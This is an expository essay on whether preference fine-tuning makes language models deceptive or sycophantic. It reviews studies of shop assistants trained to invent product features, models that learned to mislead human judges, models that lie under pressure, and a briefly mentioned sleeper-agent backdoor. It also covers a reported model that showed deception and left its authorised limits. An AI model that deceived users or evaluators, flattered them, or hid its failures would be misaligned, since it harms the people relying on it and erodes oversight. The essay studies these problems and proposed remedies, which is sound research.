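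Reporting and simulating the raters earn the same reward on questions that the raters judge correctly, but simulation earns more on questions they get wrong. Suppose raters judge 1,000 questions and get 950 right. A perfect reporter earns approval 950 times, and a perfect simulator earns it 1,000 times. The higher score does not guarantee that training will produce a simulator, because simulation may be harder to learn. It requires a model of the raters as well as of the subject.

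The truth is useful to a simulator because what a rater believes usually depends on what is true. To predict whether a person will think the diamond is safe, it helps to know whether there was a theft and whether the thief left anything visible. Similarly, a rater with a search engine is likely to find that Canberra is the capital of Australia, while one without may keep believing that it is Sydney.

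How much the truth helps in predicting a rater's approval depends on how differently the rater treats true and false answers. Suppose that half the answers are true, and that the rater approves of 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Knowing which answers are true would then reduce uncertainty about the rater's verdict by about 0.4 bits per answer. If the rater approved of 55% of the answers in each group, knowing the truth would not help predict the verdict.

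Training for approval therefore rewards a model for keeping track of the truth where raters can partly detect it, even if the model's statements are sometimes false. This incentive is absent for claims that raters can never check, unless the model needs the fact for something else.

### What may happen to the representation

Suppose a model represents Canberra as Australia's capital, and raters reward it for agreeing with users who say Sydney. After training, it answers "Sydney" to such users. At least three changes inside the model could explain this.

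The model may still represent Canberra as the capital and use this when it answers. It might detect the user's mistake, predict that a rater would accept it, and agree with the user. It would correct a more obvious mistake, such as a claim that the capital is Paris. In that case, the false answer depends on an accurate representation. If researchers altered the activations to represent Sydney as the capital, the model might give the same answer, but it would produce it the way it produces any sincere answer.

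The model might also keep the representation but stop using it for this kind of prompt. A simple rule such as "repeat the city the user named" would be enough. A probe would still find Canberra, and the model would still answer "Canberra" to a user with no opinion. But if the user had named a city, altering the representation would not change the answer, including its tone and details.

Finally, training may change the representation itself, so that the activations mark Sydney as Australia's capital. The model's statement is then false but still matches its representation. The two have not decoupled, so a probe would no longer reveal any disagreement between them.

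Premise 4 does not rule out this last possibility, because gradient updates can still alter the representation indirectly. One reason to doubt it is that many outputs usually depend on the same representation. If the model came to represent Sydney as Australia's capital, it might also put Parliament House in Sydney and give wrong answers to users with no opinion. If training includes such questions and raters mark those answers down, the reward favors keeping the accurate representation.

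This protection is weakest when raters make the same mistake whoever is asking. If nearly all raters believe that Australia's capital is Sydney, they will reward "Sydney" on neutral prompts too, and fewer of the model's outputs will depend on getting the fact right. The drift penalty may not help much, because it compares probabilities only on the prompts used in training. An error shared by raters therefore seems more likely to damage the model's representation of the fact than a preference for agreeing with each user.

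Whether the model keeps using the representation also depends on what raters reward. The model can predict approval from the user's opinion alone if raters reward any agreement. But if they reward agreement only with plausible mistakes, it also has to estimate how plausible a mistake is, which an accurate representation helps it do. All three changes could occur in one model on different subjects.

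### Lying, bullshit and error

People have words for similar differences between speakers. Someone who sincerely repeats a mistake is wrong but not lying. On the usual account, a liar says something they believe to be false to deceive someone. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* contrasts the liar with the bullshitter, who does not care whether what they say is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter can ignore it and may say something true by accident.

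A model that uses an accurate representation to give a false answer most resembles a liar. One that doesn't use its representation resembles a bullshitter, and one whose representation has changed is mistaken. The comparison to a liar is the most doubtful, because lying usually requires an intention to deceive. A model could use an accurate representation to predict what will please a rater without representing the user's beliefs as something to change. And if we treat a chatbot's replies as role play, as Shanahan does, its false statements may not be lies, just as an actor's lines aren't.

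Liang and colleagues offer a way of measuring indifference to truth. Let p be the probability a model gives to a statement being true, and let y be 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |correlation of p and y|

An index near 0 means that what the model says closely follows what it believes, and an index near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. The formula ignores the sign of the correlation because a strong negative correlation indicates systematic lying, and someone who always says the opposite of what they believe is not indifferent to the truth. A model that faithfully reports mistaken beliefs has a low index, so the measure distinguishes error from indifference to the truth.

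The index is less good at separating indifference from ordinary lying, since few liars say the opposite of everything they believe. A shop assistant might tell nearly every customer that a product has the feature they want. The correlation would be close to zero, so the index would be close to 1, but the assistant may know exactly which products lack the feature and word those answers more carefully. Another difficulty is that Liang and colleagues estimate p from the probabilities that the model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. These probabilities are also outputs, so training could change them without changing the representation.

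Comparing a model's statements with its representation of the world does not reveal every misleading answer. Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression, as when an assistant praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risk. A rater who does not know about the risk may still reward the answer, so training for approval can lead a model to mislead people even when each statement matches that representation.

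Researchers disagree about whether any of these words fit a language model. According to Liang and colleagues, Bergstrom and Ogbunu deny that such systems have beliefs in any meaningful sense and define the systems' bullshit by their designers' intentions. On that view, a model cannot lie. Liang and colleagues instead infer a model's effective beliefs from how it represents reality, and its effective intentions from the outcomes it prioritises. They also describe Hicks, Humphries and Slater's distinction between soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, and hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. Soft bullshit is easier to attribute to a model because it doesn't require that attempt.

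DeVilling (2025) goes further in *The Polite Liar* and argues that there can be bullshit without a bullshitter. On this account, a system produces bullshit whenever its reward depends on the impression its statements make and not on whether they are true. This requires no claim about the model's mind, and it explains why a chatbot may confidently invent a delivery time for a parcel it cannot track.

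But DeVilling overstates the case by claiming that human preference signals do not encode truth at all. The crowdworkers in HH-RLHF favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. The argument also infers how a system works from what its reward measures, as the sequence-prediction objection did. A reward that does not measure truth may still favour a model that tracks the truth closely, if that helps the model predict what raters will accept.

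In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose that sycophancy is closer to error. They imagine an agent that acts, receives feedback and adopts whichever of its available explanations best fits that feedback. It then chooses the action that is best according to that explanation. If none of the explanations distinguishes approval from accuracy, the agent takes approval for agreeing as a sign that it was right. It therefore keeps agreeing, and the resulting feedback supports the same mistaken explanation. The agent is mistaken about what the feedback means, so it could make this mistake whether or not it represented the capital of Australia correctly.

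This account fits a system that observes feedback and learns from it during a conversation or task. It fits ordinary preference fine-tuning less well, because the network normally does not receive the reward as an input and does not need to explain it. Such training could make a model sycophantic without the model lying about the facts, being mistaken about them, or having any view of what the raters wanted.

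## Experiments on what preference fine-tuning changes

After fine-tuning, a model that agrees with a user's false claim may still represent the relevant fact and use it, represent it but ignore it, or no longer represent it correctly. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers have to measure both what the model states and what it represents, before and after training. Most available studies measure only statements or only representations.

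### A shop assistant trained to satisfy customers

Liang and colleagues measured models' statements in a simulated shop. The models came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned two Meta models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, to act as the shop's assistant. Each conversation concerns three products of one kind, such as televisions. The assistant sees a table of eight features for each product, with some entries marked "not specified". The customer has to ask the assistant about a required feature, such as an 8K screen.

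A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer in training. It decided what to buy, and it chose the better of two conversations before learning whether the product met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training.

The real benefit to the customer was scored as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while the benefit fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing.

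This immediate feedback came from a model, but people also liked the conversations it favoured until they learned the outcome. In a study with 200 participants, half used a version of Llama-3-8b trained on the feedback. They rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average before learning what they had bought and 2.65 afterwards. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of its table, in which the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or not specified. Another language model then classified the assistant's statement about that feature as positive, negative or uncertain. The results table gives the percentage of replies that claimed the product had the feature.

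| Entry in the assistant's table | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so without asking, a customer could expect the table to list the feature 33% of the time. Before this training, about 73% of Llama-3-8b's positive claims were made when the table listed the feature. Afterwards only 39% were, barely above that baseline. Cramér's V, which measures the association between the table and the claim on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

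One customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. The table listed the button for options A and C but had no information about it for B, the cheapest. Before this training, the assistant named A and C and noted that it was unclear whether B had the button. Afterwards, it claimed that all three had the button and recommended B.

"Before" here means before the shop training. The replies from that stage already read like those of a polite chatbot, so the starting models had probably been through some post-training. The experiment therefore shows what one particular reward added, not the difference between a base model and a finished product.

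The training mainly changed how the assistant sold products, and its effects outside the shop were smaller. On *BullshitEval*, a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, vague, unsupported and misleading language became about 8 to 10 percentage points more common in Llama-3-8b after the training. Scores hardly changed on TrustLLM, a set of tests that covers factual errors and sycophancy. The average for avoiding factual errors fell from 0.44 to 0.43, and the sycophancy score, where lower is better, rose from 0.685 to 0.700.

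### The belief measure and its limits

To find out whether the assistants had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues asked each model directly whether the product contained the feature. The model had to answer 1 for yes or 2 for no. The researchers took the probability of "yes" as the model's belief and compared it with what the model had told the customer.

The Bullshit Index, which is one minus the absolute correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims, rose by 0.285 after the shop training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). "Machine Bullshit" concludes that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

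A change in the claims alone could produce a change of this size. If an assistant's beliefs were perfectly accurate, and the feature was present in half the cases and absent in the other half, Llama-3-8b's rates of positive claims would give a correlation between belief and claim of 0.76 before training and 0.40 after it. The index would rise from 0.24 to 0.60 without any change in belief.

However, this belief measure is an output that training can change. If the training had made the assistant say "yes" more often to everyone, including the researchers, the measured belief would have shifted along with the claims, whatever the activations contained. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The question also had no "not specified" option, so a model that recognized that the table lacked the information still had to favour yes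 or no.

If a model answers a direct question about a product correctly but misinforms a customer about the same product, the fact must have been available to it in at least one of the two settings. But the fact was also written in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows that a model may fail to pass on information from its prompt, and is weaker evidence about facts the model learned in pretraining.

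The index also doesn't show whether the assistant used the fact when it misled the customer. Some of the evidence suggests that it did. After training, Llama-3-8b still claimed a feature more often when it was present (97.8% of the time) than when it was absent (67.9%). An assistant that ignored the table would have claimed it equally often in both cases. In another example, a customer wanted an OLED television, and the table listed option C as LED but did not specify the panel type for A and B. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7b suggested that A and B could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours and correctly warned that C might not match, so its misleading answer depended on the table.

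Some of the harm came from paltering, which misleads with true statements. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the customer's benefit, with the others held constant. For paltering, the reduction grew from 0.49 before training to 0.89 afterwards, on a scale with a range of 2. Paltering also became much more common. However, a language model assigned the labels, and people who labelled a sample of replies from *BullshitEval* agreed with one another only slightly, so the boundary between paltering and ordinary salesmanship is uncertain.

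Liang and colleagues also report indexes of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on *BullshitEval*. These values suggest almost complete indifference to truth, but they are weaker evidence than the shop result. The analysis covered only scenarios with unfavourable information, such as a fund with high risks, and the belief question asked whether that information was true. A model that reads its prompt correctly should nearly always answer yes, and with so little variation in belief, the correlation would be close to zero even for a fairly candid assistant.

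### Comparing base and fine-tuned networks

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined representations directly in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with the finished Instruct versions and with versions whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers).

They first looked for the places where each network stores a fact, using pairs of sentences that differ only in their subject. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, for example, and "The city of Seattle is in France" is false. The method has three steps:

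1. Run the model on the true sentence and record its activations at every layer and token.
2. Run it on the false sentence, which it should label "FALSE".
3. Run the false sentence again, but replace the vector at one layer and token with the recorded vector from the true sentence.

If the replacement moves the answer towards "TRUE", that location carries information about the fact. Du and colleagues measured the effect as

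M = log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

and repeated the test at every location. Averaging over many pairs gave a map of the locations that matter. The important ones were at the subject, the object and the last token.

The maps for the base and Instruct models were almost the same. Across seven sets of statements, their correlation ranged from 0.981 to 0.998 for Llama and from 0.984 to 0.999 for Mistral. For the supervised versions it was usually above 0.97, but it dropped to −0.08 in one case, where the Mistral model labelled even false statements "TRUE" so readily that the method could not work.

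These correlations make the networks look slightly more alike than they are. Du and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and set the lower half of the range to zero. Most locations outside those three positions have little effect in either network, so they count as perfect agreement. At individual locations, the Llama maps still differed by as much as 0.2 to 0.5.

The researchers also moved activations between the models. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned model, but vectors from the fine-tuned model often failed in the base model. Post-training apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

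Du and colleagues defined each network's truth direction as the difference between its average activations for true and false statements. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. They described the similarity between the directions in the base, supervised and Instruct versions of Llama as high.

A more practical test is to check whether a direction from one network works in another. The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B Instruct. The middle columns show the accuracy of a probe trained on Instruct's own activations and of one trained on the base model's. The last two columns show the effect of steering Instruct's answers with each model's truth direction. An effect of 1 would mean that every answer flipped with full confidence.

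| Subject of the statements | Own probe | Base model's probe | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

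The base model's direction did about as well as Instruct's own, and slightly better on some subjects. Results for Mistral were similar. The steering results matter most here because they show that the direction affects the fine-tuned network's answers as well as carrying information about truth.

These methods can detect differences between base and post-trained models, since they found one in refusal. Du and colleagues extracted a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and affects whether a model declines to answer. Instruct refused every harmless request in the test when its own refusal direction was added, but only 8% of them when the base model's direction was added. Post-training had changed how the network represents this distinction but left the truth direction largely unchanged.

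They also looked for an internal cause of the change in confidence after post-training. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, make a model's probabilities flatter or sharper without changing which token ranks highest. The base and fine-tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons do not explain the loss of calibration.

This is good evidence that ordinary post-training does not erase a model's general distinction between true and false. It is weaker evidence about facts on which raters prefer the wrong answer, because the test statements were simple and uncontroversial, and a developer has no reason to reward a chatbot for denying that Paris is in France. Du and colleagues also tested 100 facts taken from the text used for supervised fine-tuning, along with a false version of each. This ensures that the training included some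 of the tested facts, but it adds no pressure to misstate them.

What a model represents as true can also change while its truth direction stays the same. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could move from the false end of the direction to the true end. Sturgeon and colleagues found small movements of this kind when they trained a model to play historical characters. A stricter test would measure the positions of disputed claims along the direction before and after training that rewards agreement with users who are wrong about them. The same test on the shop assistants could also show whether their activations still represented the quick-start button as missing.

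### More convincing answers to questions about a story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an older experiment with human judges, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) mainly measured statements and people's judgements of them. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference fine-tuning.) They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They used two reward models, one trained on judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They also trained a programming model, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

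The judges had three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program. After the training, their approval rate rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for the two story models and by 14.3 for programs, while correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues then looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The table shows how often judges accepted these wrong outputs.

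| Task and source of reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges were not simply paying less attention, since they used the full three minutes for stories both before and after fine-tuning, and spent slightly longer on the fine-tuned model's programs. Before fine-tuning, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more plausible. The model's wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote.

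The main doubt about the story results is whether the model had enough information to answer. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens. They used GPT-4o to check each shortened story and estimated that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

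They then repeated the version with general preferences, but gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they used the newer model but cut the story as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from restoring the full story.

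In the story experiment, therefore, the model mostly could not know the answer and the reward model could not check it, so training mainly rewarded persuasive arguments. The experiment is an example of training without an incentive to be accurate, and the model's behavior resembles bluffing in people. It does not show a model that represents the right answer and gives the wrong one.

Whether the set-up was unrealistic is disputed. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues regarded limited information as a feature of realistic human evaluation. In the LessWrong discussion of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, one reader reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic, but the reader disagrees. Raters do often lack information, but a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to hide the story from the model as well. Chandna and colleagues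 did not repeat the study with human judges, the version with judgements of arguments, or the training on programs. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short, but this is less severe, so the programming result is somewhat more reliable.

Wen and colleagues took one measurement inside the network, using a probing method that had detected flawed code almost perfectly in "sleeper agents". Other researchers had deliberately trained these models to write flawed code when a certain cue appeared. The method did little better than guessing on the fine-tuned programming model. Wen and colleagues infer that accidental misleading behaviour may differ from misleading behaviour that researchers build in.

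Another possibility is that there was little to find. A sleeper agent's network must represent the cue to respond to it, but a model that cannot solve a programming problem may not represent its answer as wrong, so even a perfect probe would find nothing.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

Measuring belief and correctness separately avoids part of this confusion. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) does this using only a model's outputs. It asks the model about a fact under neutral conditions, then asks again in a situation that gives the model a reason to answer differently, such as instructions to protect a client's reputation. The model is accurate if its neutral answer matches the facts, and dishonest if its answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answer.

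For example, a model might say that Australia's capital is Sydney both when asked neutrally and when writing for a tourist office that would like this to be true. MASK would count the answer as inaccurate but not dishonest. If the model answered Canberra when asked neutrally but wrote Sydney for the tourist office, MASK would count the second answer as a lie.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models of the time lied readily under pressure. This shows that greater accuracy does not by itself make a model's statements match its beliefs. It doesn't show that preference fine-tuning caused the lies, because MASK compares a model's answers in different situations, not before and after training. A model told to protect a client may also say false things simply because it follows instructions. MASK infers beliefs from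 answers to neutral questions, which are also outputs, so it shares the main weakness of the belief measure in the shop, though repeated neutral questions make a stray answer less likely to count as a belief.

### Inside a sycophantic answer

Sycophancy is a useful case for studying activations because researchers can ask the same question with and without a user's opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues compared the two versions using the logit lens, which applies the network's final step, turning a vector into token probabilities, to the vectors in earlier layers. This shows which answer the model would give the highest probability if the calculation stopped at each layer.

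When the prompt included a user's mistaken opinion, the preference for the user's answer emerged in the later layers, and the internal representations diverged from those for the neutral question. Replacing activations from one run with those from the other suggested that these differences helped cause the change of answer. Opinions stated in the first person ("I believe…") had a stronger effect than those attributed to someone else, while a claim to expertise made little difference.

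If earlier layers favour the right answer and later ones override it, the model has not simply lost the fact. But an early preference for the right token is weaker evidence of this than a belief-like representation would be, because it may reflect only how often the words occur together. The divergence in the representations also doesn't show whether the model keeps the fact unchanged or partly adopts the user's view while it answers.

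The 2026 study by Ying and colleagues adds to this uncertainty, because their probes detected sycophantic answers reliably only after training on examples of such answers. This counts against the simple view that a single truth signal still marks "Canberra" as correct when the model says "Sydney". The stable directions found by Du and colleagues may also not be the ones that matter when a user pushes for a false answer.

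Neither study shows that preference fine-tuning created the mechanism, because Wang and colleagues varied the prompt and Ying and colleagues varied the kind of statement, rather than the training. A base model may also agree with the first speaker in a conversation, since people often do so in the text it learned from. To isolate the effect of a reward, researchers would have to apply the same methods to a model before and after training with that reward.

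Research on toxicity gives some idea of what such a comparison might find. Du and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues of how direct preference optimisation makes a model less toxic. The model learned many small changes that bypassed the components that promote toxic text, but the components themselves remained. If training for approval affects facts in the same way, a model could keep an accurate representation but stop relying on it for some prompts. The analogy is limited because many more answers depend on a model's knowledge of a fact than on its ability to produce insults.

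### Two models that OpenAI withdrew or held back

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

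OpenAI's usual tests had not caught the problem, and its release process included no specific test for sycophancy. In a trial, users seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

This case supports the argument about approval more directly than most laboratory studies do, because real users supplied some of the reward and the product became more flattering. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of user ratings. Its account also covers only answers and user reactions, so it does not show whether the model still represented a user's plan as bad while praising it.

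Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from ordinary preference fine-tuning, in which paid annotators judge answers to other people's questions. The distinction matters because an annotator has less reason than the user to enjoy a compliment, and may have instructions to check the facts.

Less is known about a more recent case. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had reportedly shown more deception and had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

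Such results do not show which part of training caused the behaviour. A model that carries out long tasks may learn to hide a failure, as in the example of the hidden installation errors, because a rater approves of a clean report or because it can pass an automatic check without doing the work. A deceptive report also does not show what the model represented when it wrote the report. To count the case as evidence about preference fine-tuning, we would need to know which rewards the model received and whether the behaviour appeared only after it received them.

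## Whether fine-tuning can reward accurate statements

Preference fine-tuning pushes a model towards a false statement only where the reward favours that statement. Developers could instead reward answers for being true. Some philosophers argue that this makes accuracy about the world part of the function of the model's internal states, which training on prediction alone may not do. If so, fine-tuning can either tie a model's statements to the facts or separate them from its beliefs, depending on what is rewarded.

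### How fine-tuning could make accuracy part of a model's function

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the vectors inside a language model could be about dogs or uranium when the model has only processed text. They draw on teleosemantics, a family of theories in which what a representation is about depends on its function, and its function depends on why evolution or learning kept it. For example, every heart both pumps blood and thumps, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped animals survive.

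By this standard, it is doubtful that prediction makes a model's states about the world. A model succeeds in pretraining by giving "Sydney" a high probability wherever people write "Sydney", so its success depends on the text and not on where the capital is. Coelho Mollo and Millière find a clearer source in preference fine-tuning. Their argument has three premises:

1. An internal state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training kept it because it does.
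2. The internal states of language models carry information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote the training text.
3. When fine-tuning rewards factual accuracy, it keeps internal states that help to produce accurate answers, because of the information they carry.

They conclude that such states represent the world, and that the answers these states help to produce are about the world too, whether or not anyone interprets them. (They argue more tentatively that pretraining alone may be enough in limited domains such as Othello.)

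Fine-tuning can reward accuracy if, for example, judges compare pairs of answers and consider only which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation then makes the model more likely to give the answers they prefer. If a pattern in the model's activations helps it name Canberra as Australia's capital because the pattern carries information about Australia, training keeps the pattern for that reason.

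Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model that sometimes hallucinates can still have states with the function of tracking the world. Similarly, a diseased heart still has the function of pumping. The argument explains what would make an answer a failure, but not how often fine-tuned models fail.

Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure that isn't what makes language models impressive, could decide whether a model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states are about anything is separate from how impressively it performs, since many simple organisms have internal states that are about something.

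Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also has a strange consequence. Suppose that pretraining alone happened to give a network exactly the same parameters as a fine-tuned one. The two networks would have the same activations and give the same answers. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that if a state in the fine-tuned network got its content from fine-tuning, the same state in the pretrained network would lack that content. No probe could detect this difference. Their argument therefore concerns what a representation means much more than how accurate it is or whether the model uses it.

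### Raters who cannot check the facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their argument to domains where fine-tuning makes factual accuracy an explicit criterion. Their example assumes that the judges apply this criterion. Real raters told to prefer accurate answers can do so only as far as they can tell which answers are accurate.

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that fine-tuning relies on people to judge a model's answers. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that fine-tuning tends to select against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate, so truth can still help shape the model. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* objects that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs.

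Whether fine-tuning rewards accurate statements probably depends on what the raters can find out. If a rater looks up Australia's capital in an atlas and rewards "Canberra", the fact that Canberra is the capital helps to explain the reward. If the rater instead misremembers the capital and rewards "Sydney", that mistaken belief explains the reward. A rater who has no idea may just choose the more fluent answer, in which case training strengthens whatever makes answers sound authoritative.

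Even perfectly reliable raters do not fully determine the function, because reporting the truth and simulating the raters earn the same reward. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts. A model might therefore track something like "true as far as a checker can tell", which has no ordinary name.

A person can supply the reward, provided that their verdict depends on the fact. A reader of the post objects that engineers also tune simple controllers, and that a person judges success in both cases. But someone who tunes an oven's controller with a thermometer ties it to the temperature much more closely than someone who goes by feel.

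### Ratings given after the outcome

The most direct way to make reward depend more on accuracy is to give raters better evidence, such as a search engine, an expert's notes or a complete log of what an agent did. Raters can then check answers against this evidence and reward those that pass. They can still reward a false or misleading answer if the evidence does not cover it.

Liang and colleagues delay the rating instead. They call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Let U(s) be how well a customer's decision turns out if the world is in state s. A customer who rates a conversation immediately can only estimate the value of the decision as

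V(before) = Σ b(s) U(s)

where b(s) is the probability the customer gives to s after talking to the assistant. The assistant can raise this value by changing the customer's beliefs. With hindsight, the value is

V(after) = Σ w(s) U(s)

where w(s) comes from a simulator that the developer keeps separate from the conversation.

Suppose a television has a 20% chance of having the 8K screen a customer wants, and buying it is worth 1 to the customer if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If the assistant persuades the customer that the chance is 90%, the customer expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and buys the television, which turns out to be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. If the assistant gives the true chance, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. The exaggeration therefore gets a higher rating than the honest answer if the customer rates immediately, but a lower one if the customer rates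 in hindsight.

Liang and colleagues tested the method in the simulated shop where immediate ratings had led assistants to invent product features. Llama-3.1-70B again played the customer, but this time it simulated whether the purchase met the customer's requirement before choosing the better conversation. In one example, none of the shop's televisions had an 8K screen. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two did, while an assistant trained on hindsight ratings said that none did.

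In the study with 200 participants, the other half talked to a version of Llama-3-8b trained on hindsight ratings.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

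Honesty barely lowered initial satisfaction, and customers were much better off. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, but some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On TrustLLM, the average score for avoiding factual errors was 0.50, compared with 0.44 before any training on the shopping scenarios. The sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

The method works only if an outcome reveals the falsehood. Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing further, so an assistant that wrongly told them no product was suitable would not have been penalized. Many false statements also have no consequences that the user would notice, and the consequences of others take years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes would need more elaborate simulations.

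The simulator may also be wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant cannot influence the simulator's mistakes and so has no incentive to distort them. This removes the reward for manipulating the rater, but the assistant is still rewarded for matching the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a product will work, the assistant still earns a good rating for telling the customer that it will.

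Xu and colleagues doubt that better rewards are enough, because an agent that mistakes approval for accuracy may stay sycophantic no matter how large the reward for honesty is. In their experiments with six model families, safe behaviour appeared only within narrow ranges of reward settings. They propose shaping what an agent can believe about its feedback. Hindsight ratings may help even if this theory is right, because they produce cases where a pleasing answer gets a bad rating.

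### Answers that a program can check

An automatic check removes the rater's beliefs from the reward, but it relies on its stored answers being correct. If the person who compiled them thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the check would reward "Sydney".

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* tests this method on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The researchers trained them on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several pieces of information. Accuracy on new HotpotQA questions rose from 19% to 31% for Llama, from 25% to 31% for Mistral and from 24% to 26% for Qwen. On three other sets of questions, every model's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. Rewarding correct answers thus improved accuracy on the kind of question used in training without noticeably improving it in general.

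Such a reward also ignores confidence, so a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times scores no worse than one that gives eight different wrong answers. The paper concludes that correctness rewards degrade calibration, but its results show little change. The calibration error, averaged over the four collections, rose from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama and from 0.201 to 0.206 for Mistral, and was almost unchanged for Qwen.

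### Rewards for the right level of confidence

A proper scoring rule can make confidence part of the reward. Suppose the model gives an answer and states a confidence c. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One possible reward is

r = y − (c − y)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The best stated confidence is c = p, which gives a reward of p². The reward also favours the answer most likely to be right, because p² increases with p.

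Both parts of the reward are necessary. If developers scored only the confidence, with −(c − y)², the expected score at c = p would be −p(1 − p). A model could then get a perfect score by answering "banana" to every question about capital cities and stating a confidence of 0%, so its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but its answers would be useless.

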